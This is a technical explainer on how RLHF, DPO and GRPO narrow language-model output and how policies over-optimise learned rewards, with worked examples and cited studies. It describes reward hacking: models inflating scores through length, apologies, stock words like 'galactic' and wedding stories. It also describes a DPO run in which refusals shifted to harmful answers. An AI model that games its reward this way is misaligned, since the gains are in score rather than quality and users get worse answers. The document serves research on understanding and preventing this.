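Suppose that a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B. The Bradley–Terry formula then sets the reward gap at log(p/(1 − p)). If the reference policy gives both answers the same probability, their ratio at the optimum is

π*(A|x)/π*(B|x) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

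With a 60 to 40 preference and β = 0.1, the model is 1.5^10, or about 58, times as likely to give the favourite as the alternative, so it gives the favourite 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues proved the general version, in which each answer's power is multiplied by its probability under the reference model. The table shows how often the optimal model gives the favourite in some other cases.

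| Raters' preference | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55 to 45 | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80 to 20 | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Only β = 1 reproduces the raters' own split, and that is ten to a hundred times the usual setting.

Whether this is a fault depends on why the raters disagree. If they are checking an arithmetic problem and a quarter of them make a mistake, we want the model to give the right answer nearly always, and sharpening works like a majority vote. Slocum and colleagues accept this, and note that random error probably explains much of the disagreement in HH-RLHF, the dataset they trained on, where raters disagree in 37% of cases.

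The Bradley–Terry formula treats error, indifference and real differences in taste the same way. When raters have no strong preference between two synonyms, a slight lean toward one is enough to make the optimal model use it nearly all the time. Slocum and colleagues connect this to the sharp rise of ChatGPT's typical words in academic papers after its release. They also give an example where the loss of variety hurts performance. Suppose that 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. On a problem that needs coordinates, the tuned model may keep trying constructions, so extra attempts help little.

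With typicality bias (a positive α), the small gaps between good answers mostly favour what the reference policy already produces most. If the gaps were random, tuning would favour a common answer on one prompt and a rare one on another. The bias would also lead models trained on similar text to settle on similar answers, even if different companies tuned them with different raters.

### When the reference policy outvotes the raters

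So far, the two answers have started out equally likely. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when they don't. At β = 1, each answer's probability under the optimal policy is proportional to its probability under the reference policy multiplied by its share of the raters' preferences.

They use the prompt "Please suggest a drink". Suppose the reference policy suggests coffee 90% of the time and tea 10%, while 60% of raters prefer tea to coffee. At β = 1, multiplying each drink's reference probability by the share of raters who prefer it gives 0.36 for coffee and 0.06 for tea, so the tuned model still suggests coffee 86% of the time. At β = 0.1, the raters' preference counts for much more, and the model suggests tea 86% of the time. At β = 0.01, it almost never suggests coffee.

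A β of about 0.16 would reproduce the 60 to 40 split here. But the right value depends on the reference policy's starting shares, which vary from prompt to prompt, so no single β works for every prompt.

In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the tuned model virtually ignores a minority preference. This differs slightly from mode collapse, which concerns how concentrated the output is rather than how far it departs from what raters want. If 99% of raters preferred tea, a model that always suggested tea would show mode collapse but distort their preferences very little.

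Xiao and colleagues show that the distortion remains even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly, although earlier explanations often blamed inaccurate reward models. Replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same mathematical family doesn't remove it either, because the reference probabilities still multiply the result. Stopping training early reduces the distortion, but the training target is still distorted.

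To see whether extreme cases are common, they generated pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and compared their probabilities under the reference policy. Very often, one answer was vastly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect length is partly responsible, since an answer's probability shrinks rapidly with its length.

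This measurement compares exact strings of words, so it probably overstates the problem. Preference collapse between two strings doesn't have to mean collapse between two opinions, because a long answer can be improbable as a string even though answers like it are common. If a reference policy gives one short answer 10% of the time and otherwise picks evenly from a million long ones, the short answer is more than 100,000 times as probable as any particular long one, but 90% of the output is still long and varied.

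### A narrow target

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) makes the most general version of the argument. Training moves the policy towards the optimum π*, so if π* puts nearly all its probability on one answer, successful training produces collapse. Better algorithms and more computing power only bring the policy closer to π*.

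GX-Chen and colleagues show how narrow π* can be using a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used. If two answers start out equally probable and their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward ends up more than 10^43 times as probable as the other. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 0.1 means that 52.5% of raters prefer the higher-reward answer.

They also work out when two answers with different rewards end up equally probable:

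r(B) − r(A) = β · [log π_ref(A|x) − log π_ref(B|x)]

In the drinks example, tea and coffee are equally likely at a β of about 0.18. Above that, the reference policy's favourite is more likely, and below it the raters' favourite is. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a small simulation with two good regions, one with a reward of 0.75 and the other with a reward of 1 but a lower starting probability. The formula predicts that the two regions are equally likely at β = 0.132, and in the simulation the more likely region did switch between 0.15 and 0.10. So β largely determines which answer is most likely. It can balance two particular answers, but it is poorly suited to keeping many good answers likely at once.

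The first section gave the direction of the KL penalty as part of the reason for narrowing, but GX-Chen and colleagues find that β, the reward gaps and the reference probabilities matter more. They find that penalties in either direction can have varied or narrow optima. Their conference paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), keeps this conclusion. The usual intuition about direction comes from fitting a simple curve to a target with two peaks. Averaging the divergence over the curve's own samples makes the curve settle on one peak, while averaging over the target's samples makes it stretch across both. This reasoning doesn't carry over directly to a language model, which is flexible enough to represent both peaks.

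Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, as do Xiao and colleagues. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that the pressure to collapse comes from maximising the average reward, and that the penalty opposes it. The mathematics favours this second account. As Xiao and colleagues show, with no penalty the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, even if raters prefer it by only 51 to 49. A penalty makes that outcome less extreme, but at its usual strength it does too little. It also pulls the policy back towards answers the reference policy already favoured, which doesn't help a good answer that was rare to begin with.

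### Nonzero probabilities and equal rewards

There are two objections to the claim that the objective itself produces collapse, and both rest on correct mathematics.

As long as rewards are finite and the KL penalty's weight β is above zero, every answer that was possible under the reference policy remains possible at the optimum. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) rely on this property in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, where they train one model to insert errors into mathematical reasoning and another to detect them. They argue that the penalty prevents mode collapse because it gives every action a nonzero probability.

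But a nonzero probability can be very small. With an 80 to 20 preference, equal starting probabilities and β = 0.1, the less popular answer appears about once in a million completions. A user who asked for a coffee joke 100 times a day would wait about 29 years, on average, to see the less popular one. The guarantee rules out collapse in the strictest sense, where one answer has a probability of exactly 1, but it does very little to ensure that users see varied answers.

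The other objection is that the optimum preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two answers with exactly the same reward. Four jokes told 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time would keep those proportions at any β if the reward model scored them equally. On this view, training discards bad answers and preserves the variety among good ones.

A reward model that outputs a decimal number will almost never score two different jokes exactly the same. At β = 0.01, a reward gap of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 148, although it corresponds to a preference of only 51 to 49. If typicality bias is real, the more familiar of two equally good jokes will also score slightly higher on average.

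Exact ties occur when a program checks the answers, as in mathematics, where every correct answer typically scores 1 and every wrong one 0. The optimal policy then keeps the reference policy's proportions among correct answers. If one correct method starts out 15 times as common as another, it remains 15 times as common, and lowering β doesn't change that ratio. Supervised fine-tuning may have narrowed the reference policy before training on the reward begins.

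Real training can also do worse than the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to produce a random number, either 1 or 2. Both answers earned the same reward, so the optimal policy would have kept the reference policy's balance between them. But across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single answer. In most of them it was 1, which the base model already favoured. At the optimum, 1 would have remained the more common answer, so the training process itself, rather than the objective, must have caused the other runs to settle on 2.

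## How each training update favours answers that are already common

RLHF can reward an answer only when the policy produces it. If the mugging pun makes up 60 of 100 samples and an equally good joke makes up 20, the pun influences the update three times as often. This can widen the gap between their frequencies during training, even though the optimum of the KL-penalised objective would keep their original proportions.

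### One update, worked through

The simplest policy to analyse has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each complete answer to a prompt. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_k)

Leaving out the KL penalty, the average reward is r̄ = Σ p_k r_k. A small increase in z_i raises p_i at the rate p_i(1 − p_i) and lowers every other p_k at the rate p_i p_k. The effect on the average reward is therefore

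∂r̄/∂z_i = p_i r_i − p_i Σ p_k r_k = p_i (r_i − r̄)

An answer's advantage is r_i − r̄. On average, a training step changes an answer's logit by the product of the learning rate, the answer's probability and its advantage.

Suppose that the pun has a probability of 60%, the joke about giving up coffee for twenty minutes has 20%, and a dud that makes no sense has the other 20%. The two good jokes earn 1 and the dud earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8. With a learning rate of 1, one step has these effects:

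| | Probability | Advantage | Logit change | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging pun | 60% | 0.2 | +0.12 | 64.1% |
| Twenty-minute joke | 20% | 0.2 | +0.04 | 19.7% |
| Dud | 20% | −0.8 | −0.16 | 16.2% |

The pun was 3 times as common as the joke with the same reward and is now 3.25 times as common. The twenty-minute joke has become rarer, although its reward was above average.

Those figures average over all possible draws. In a single draw, a rare answer moves the logits more than a common one, which *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) treats as a form of self-regulation. Drawing the twenty-minute joke raises its own logit by 0.16, while drawing the pun raises the pun's by only 0.08. But the model draws the pun three times as often, and the pun also gains more when the model draws the dud. That draw lowers the dud's logit and raises the others in proportion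 to their probabilities, by 0.48 for the pun and 0.16 for the twenty-minute joke. In this example, draws of the dud account for four fifths of the difference between the pun's average gain and the twenty-minute joke's.

Training changes the probability of a common answer faster than that of a rare one, whether up or down. A common answer with a below-average reward therefore becomes less likely faster than a rare one would, so the most frequent answer at the start doesn't always come to dominate. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, saw this in small models trained from scratch on mathematics problems with solutions in several formats. One model began with 62% of its solutions in one format and 28% in another. Reinforcement learning made it switch almost entirely to the second format within one pass through the data. In most of their runs, the format that came to dominate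 was the most accurate one. But when they doubled the amount of training text in the first format, that format dominated instead, even though the starting shares were similar and it was less accurate, and the model's overall accuracy fell.

### Equal rewards in theory

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, by Sinha, Elango and Liu, builds its case on the same update. For any two answers, its main theorem states that

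d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where a is the advantage. The proof assumes one free logit per answer, exact averages instead of samples, infinitely small steps, and no KL penalty or entropy bonus. The abstract describes the log-ratio as changing linearly with the difference in reward, but the theorem also contains the probabilities. They are what separates equally good answers. If two answers share the same advantage a, the right-hand side is a(p_i − p_j), so the commoner one pulls ahead as long as a is positive.

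Sinha and colleagues go on to argue that the ratio grows exponentially and that collapse is inevitable even with equal rewards. That goes further than the theorem. As the dud disappears, the average reward approaches 1 and the good jokes' advantage approaches zero, so the pun's lead grows ever more slowly. Solving the equations for the three jokes gives these figures:

| Learning rate × steps | Pun | Twenty-minute joke | Dud | Pun's lead over its equal |
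|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 3 times |
| 10 | 79% | 16% | 5% | 5 times |
| 100 | 93% | 7% | 0.6% | 14 times |
| 1,000 | 98% | 2% | 0.05% | 42 times |

The pun eventually becomes the most common joke, but its lead grows roughly with the square root of training time. If all three jokes earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the average update would change nothing.

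They also tested the idea on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. Samples reached both destinations early in training, but by the end nearly all went to the one with 35 paths. If all 42 paths had been used equally, only 83% of samples would have gone there. Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the answer's frequency.

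With exact updates, a KL penalty would eventually bring the two good jokes back to their original ratio of 3 to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, explains why that protection can fail in practice. A real network usually can't represent the exact optimum, so training produces an imperfect policy, and at a small β the objective gives much more weight to accuracy than to staying close to the reference. In his example with three valid answers, one policy almost keeps the reference proportions and gives a valid answer 93% of the time. Another is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. Below a β of about 0.064, the narrower policy scores better on the objective.

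### Turner and Einhorn's proposal

Turner and Einhorn (2023) argue in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* that ordinary methods let a model receive unlimited reinforcement from one kind of reward. In their example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", which earns a reward of 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF, compares each reward with an estimate of what the policy usually earns. In the example, this estimate is reset to the last reward after each completion. A "wedding" after a "party" therefore beats the estimate and a "party" after a "wedding" falls short of it, which pushes the probability of "wedding" towards 100%.

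One proposed alternative is to compare each reward with a prediction for that particular word. The updates stop once the predictions are accurate, which leaves "wedding" at about 62%.

To test this, Einhorn trained a tiny transformer to play the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous moves. PPO quickly settled on the best strategy, alternating between cooperating and defecting. The new method did not collapse onto one strategy, but its results varied between runs, and the policy seemed to drift slowly towards choosing at random. A planned comparison on pretrained language models produced no result because the models could not learn the text adventure used as the task.

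One commenter replied that the swinging estimate comes from the learning rate in the example and doesn't cause the collapse. The softmax update supports this. With an exact average as the baseline, the advantage of "wedding" is 0.5 × (1 − p), which shrinks as p rises but never reaches zero, so the logit still grows without limit. Turner and Einhorn were right that the reinforcement is unlimited, but ordinary reward maximisation is meant to end with the model always giving the answer that earns more. Turner later added that empirical evidence had made him think RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had believed.

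### When good answers go unsampled

Training on samples adds a narrowing effect that the exact equations leave out. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) ran GRPO for 300 steps on a toy problem with 20 possible answers, three of them correct, and no KL penalty. When the correct answers started in the ratio 4:2:1, the most common one came to dominate in all five runs, and the effective number of correct answers fell from 2.6 to about 1.2.

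When the three answers started out equally likely, every run still collapsed onto one of them. One answer won in three runs, and the other two won in one run each. On average, an update does not separate equally likely answers, but a small batch rarely contains them in equal numbers, and later updates enlarge any lead that arises by chance. The same process could explain why some of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs, described in the last section, settled on the number 2 when the base model had favoured 1.

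A rare answer is also missing from most batches. With eight samples per prompt, an answer with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of batches. In the others, it gets no direct reinforcement and loses probability to the correct answers that do appear. Lochab and colleagues call this loss irreversible, which is a little too strong, because a rare answer is still strongly reinforced when it does appear. Reinforcement also stops once every sampled answer is correct, because all the advantages in the group are then zero. By then the model may have lost most of its variety, and the reward does nothing to restore it.

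Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, base their theory on missed answers. They assume that a checker scores only a finite sample from the base model, and that correct answers outside the sample earn a reward of 0. Correct answers that were more probable to begin with are therefore more likely to gain probability, which they call selection bias. With eight samples, an answer with a probability of 20% has an 83% chance of appearing at least once, while one with a probability of 2% has a 15% chance. At the usual values of β, the optimal policy strongly favours the correct answers that appeared.

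They also describe a reinforcement bias, in which a correct answer gains probability in proportion to its original probability. Their proof assumes that the checker has found every correct answer. In that case, the probabilities of all correct answers grow by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same. The narrowing among correct answers in their model must therefore come from selection.

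*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) provides direct evidence from a larger model, which was trained with GRPO to write mathematical proofs for the checker Lean, with 32 attempts per theorem. For the first 800 theorems, the study ranked the attempts by their original probability and checked which correct proofs had become more likely by the end of training. Correct proofs that were already common often had, but the rarest almost never had. The trained model solved more theorems than the original model when each had only a few attempts per theorem, but fewer when each had hundreds.

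This bias puzzles He and colleagues, because the GRPO objective gives a rare proof as much credit as a common one for the same relative increase in probability. They suspect that the optimiser causes it. Taking two or three optimisation steps on each batch instead of one reduced the bias, perhaps because GRPO limits how far a batch can change any answer's probability, so common proofs reach the limit and later steps raise the probability of rare ones. However, those runs also used a stronger KL penalty, which helped somewhat by itself.

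### Falling entropy

Researchers often track narrowing during a training run by measuring policy entropy. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) defines this as the entropy of the next-token probabilities, −Σ p log p, averaged over the tokens of the model's own responses. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Because this is an average per token, the effect compounds over an answer. If every answer had 100 tokens, the effective number of different strings would fall from about 150 million to about 1,100.

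Entropy also fell through most of training in the two GRPO runs that *VIMPO* (2026) used as baselines. The paper's own method also reached low entropy quickly, with small recoveries later. The details of the algorithm affect how much entropy is lost, since *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that GRPO's entropy collapses while the related methods DAPO and GSPO partly preserve it.

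Some decline in entropy is normal, because a model should become less uncertain as it learns the right answer. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites earlier work in which performance rose as entropy fell, along a predictable exponential curve. Token entropy is also an imperfect measure of how varied the answers are. Lochab and colleagues point out that a model can stay uncertain about its wording while it settles on one method. Most of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, so it applies only indirectly to chatbots that developers tune with a reward model.

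### What DPO does to a pair

Because basic DPO doesn't sample, its updates work differently. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, write m for the gap in reward that the policy currently implies. The gradient of the loss raises log π(A) and lowers log π(B) with the same weight:

β · σ(−m) · [∇ log π(A|x) − ∇ log π(B|x)]

The factor σ(−m) is 0.5 when the policy implies no preference and 0.27 when it implies a 73% preference for A.

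If each answer has its own free logit, this update raises A's logit, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves the rest unchanged. The size of the change doesn't depend on how common A is. A's probability always rises in this setup, but in real models it often falls. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the likelihoods of preferred and rejected answers both dropped sharply after DPO, even on test prompts.

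In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability. They produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers, so it doesn't require long texts or conflicts between prompts. In every run, the preferred word's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 at some point in training. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

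Their explanation is that a language model calculates each word's logit by multiplying its internal state, which is a list of numbers, by a list of numbers for that word, so it can't change each logit independently. DPO moves the state in the direction of the preferred word's list minus the rejected word's list. If the two words are similar, the subtraction cancels much of what their lists share, and moving in the remaining direction may raise a third word's logit more than either of theirs.

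In a made-up example where DPO trains a model to prefer "No" to "Never", each word is represented by two numbers. "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−1.5, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (0.5, 1), and a step of twice that vector raises the logit of "No" by 1, lowers that of "Never" by 1.5 and raises that of "Yes" by 3. With starting probabilities of 85% for "No", 1% for "Never" and 14% for "Yes", "No" falls to 45% and "Yes" rises to 55%. The DPO loss still improves because "No" has become more likely relative to "Never".

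Displacement is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as "yes" without a capital letter, but it can also do serious damage. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the training pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop.

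*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points to another possible cause. A single DPO step on one pair worked as intended and barely affected an unrelated answer, but updates on related examples could lower the probability of the preferred answer. This is compatible with Razin and colleagues' result, since they followed many steps on one prompt.

Like the RL loop, DPO can favour tokens that are already likely. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026), drawing on work by Ren and Sutherland, shows that pushing down an unwanted token raises the logits of the alternatives in proportion to their current probabilities, just as draws of the dud mainly helped the pun. For one-word answers, the push towards the preferred word cancels this effect. In longer answers, the cancellation fails once the preferred and rejected texts diverge, because their later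 tokens follow different words. At those points in the rejected text, the alternatives that were already most likely gain most.

Basic DPO trains on fixed pairs, so it lacks the rest of the loop. This removes one source of narrowing, but also a check on accidental changes. If reinforcement learning accidentally made "Yes" more common, "Yes" would soon appear in a batch and receive a low reward. Basic DPO never samples the answers that gain probability, so it can keep raising the probability of an answer that no rater has seen.

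## Reward over-optimisation and the patterns it produces

The updates described in the last section can narrow a model's output even when every score is accurate. But a reward model only estimates what raters prefer, and heavy training on that estimate can make answers worse while their scores keep rising. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

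### Why scores and quality separate

Suppose an answer's learned score is its true quality plus an error. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers then favours both good answers and answers with large positive errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) work out the simplest case in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance, an answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of only 1. Errors like these make the gains in quality smaller than the gains in score, but a higher score still means higher expected quality, so they can't explain a decline in quality.

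A decline occurs only if the reward model's errors grow as the policy changes. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that optimisation itself moves the policy towards text where the reward model has to extrapolate. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep adding points for length well after extra text has stopped helping.

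An example adapted from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how quality can rise and then fall. A policy can give a good answer (quality 0.9), a mediocre one (0.6) or a bad one (0.4). The learned score gives 60% of its weight to quality and 40% to an irrelevant feature. In this version, only the bad answer has that feature, so the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The table gives the optimal policy at three strengths of the KL penalty.

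| | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.03 | 47% | 0.1% | 53% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| β = 0.01 | 0.1% | almost 0% | 99.9% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Mild optimisation mostly shifts the policy from the mediocre answer towards the good one, because the reward model ranks those two correctly. Stronger optimisation shifts it towards the rare bad answer, which the reward model ranks too highly. Checking the reward model on pairs of answers from the starting policy would probably miss this error, because only about 4% of those pairs include the bad answer.

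### The gold-model experiment

Measuring real quality throughout training would take a very large number of human ratings. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They optimised a policy against each proxy, recording both the proxy and gold scores throughout.

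"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compares two ways of optimising a policy against a proxy reward model. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and software keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights. The other method is reinforcement learning with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty. The paper measures distance from the starting policy as d = √KL. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of about 5.9.

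The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. One of their sample questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on gold. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, at 0.95 and 0.55. The gold model evidently has faults of its own, since it preferred the pothole to the sponge. Single questions are erratic, but the averages over many questions follow smooth curves:

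Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. Here α and β are fitted numbers, unrelated to the typicality weight and KL penalty those letters stood for earlier. Some later accounts get the second formula wrong. For example, the 2026 survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* uses the best-of-n form for reinforcement learning too, which makes the losses grow too quickly with distance.

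In the best-of-n formula, α is the rate at which the gold score rises at the start. In the reinforcement learning formula, α is the gain at d = 1, where the logarithm is zero. That formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't hold very close to the start. In both, β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces the gains. Gao and colleagues suggest that β mostly reflects the reward model's failures on unfamiliar text, and that ordinary noise causes a gap between α and the steeper slope of the proxy score.

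To find the peak for reinforcement learning, set the slope of the curve, α − β − β log d, to zero. This gives log d = α/β − 1, and the gain there is β times d. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72:

| Distance d | KL | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |

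The curve is flat near its peak, so stopping a little late loses little of the gain, but a long enough run loses all of it. The position of the peak is very sensitive to β. Reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL of 7.4 to 20 and raises the gain at the peak to 1.79. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β).

Results improved in a regular pattern as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, while β fell with increasing size, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More data also helped, though the coefficients changed less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but going over the same 2,000 four times did not.

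A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started from a higher score, but their scores peaked at almost the same KL.

The KL penalty also protected less against over-optimisation than intended. At any distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so adding it was like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar result for image generators, where runs with and without a penalty showed much the same faults at the same reward.

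The best-of-n formula, chosen using values of n up to 1,000, also correctly predicted the later results for values up to 60,000. The experiment can't show how far human ratings depart from what people want, because the gold model is correct by definition.

### The same curve without a reward model

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each at seven values of β, the KL weight. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset.

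Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference policy. With the loosest KL constraints, models did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to decline almost immediately. The largest, with 6.9 billion, declined less, and under IPO it showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the rise and fall than for the exact formula.

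Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to preference comparisons that don't determine a single best policy. Suppose one rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and the reference policy gives both equal probability. A policy that gives each 50% has the lowest possible DPO loss, but so does one that gives A and B equal but tiny probabilities and puts the rest on an unrated answer C.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small network on a single preference pair to choose paths through a branching diagram. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, a large share of the probability moved to paths outside that pair, often concentrating on a few of them. Over-optimisation can therefore narrow a policy even when no reward model scores its output.

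### Tests on larger models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. They wanted to know how much the peak gold score depends on the amount of preference data. Their theory limits the gain to

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

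where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of gold scores and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With few comparisons, allowing more divergence stops helping once K reaches the logarithmic term. More data raises this ceiling only slowly, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases √(log M) by just 41%.

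In the main experiment, a curve in √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, and a curve in log M for 99.0%. The data barely distinguish the two, but they rule out much faster growth. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and reweighted sampled answers, and did not train a policy.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. The reward model for mental health counselling had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists, and the one for creative writing had learned from people's choices between stories. They checked quality on separate benchmarks that did not involve the reward models.

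The learned scores rose throughout the 200 training steps, while both benchmarks peaked and then declined. The counselling score fell from 3.69 to 3.37, and the writing score from 58.9 to 54.8. A second AI judge gave higher counselling scores overall, but they fell by a similar amount, from 3.85 to 3.54. So a much larger and more recent model still over-optimises, although two tasks are too few to show whether size changes the shape of the curve.

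### Weddings, apologies and length

Researchers at OpenAI once over-optimised a GPT model for a positive sentiment score. Whatever the prompt, its stories eventually turned to a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model ended its story with a section break and started an unrelated one about a wedding.

A weak classifier scored the text on how positive it sounded, and it was probably more confident about weddings than about other happy events. Stories that drifted towards a wedding would then have scored above average, so each update would have made the drift more likely. The score also didn't depend on whether the story suited the prompt, so a wedding could score well for any prompt. This is an anecdote, and no controlled comparison confirms the explanation.

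A reward model that takes the prompt into account doesn't necessarily prevent this. By the end of training, almost all stories from Baldo and colleagues' writing model contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. In counselling, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost zero to about 60%. Patterns also spread to the reasoning that the writing model produced before each story, although the reward model didn't score it. The share of this reasoning that named the prompts' source, a Reddit forum, rose from 1% to 59%.

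*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to reward apologies. The policy kept apologising to get the inflated reward until training collapsed. The paper covers the case only briefly, but the update rule shows how such a habit can take over. Suppose that an apology adds one point to any answer. When 10% of answers apologise, those answers score 0.9 above the average and training reinforces them. When 90% apologise, a plain answer scores 0.9 below the average, so training makes plain answers less likely. Once every answer apologises, the bonus no longer affects the comparison between them, and nothing in the reward favours a return to plain answers.

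Length bias is subtler because longer answers are often better. Raters may choose longer answers for their extra information, and the reward model can then learn to reward length itself. This gives the policy an easy way to raise its score by adding text. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, one reinforcement learning method made a small Qwen model's answers 47% longer on average. Its win rate on a chat benchmark rose from 15.8% to 26.4%, but only from 15.5% to 21.4% after a correction for length. Judging by these figures, nearly half of the apparent improvement came from length.

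DPO also learns to use length as a shortcut. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained more of the implied reward in small models than in large ones, and more under tight KL constraints than under loose ones. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or little freedom to change, relies on the simplest feature that separates chosen answers from rejected ones. Correcting for length changed the quality curve, but quality still peaked and then fell, so length can't have been the only weakness.

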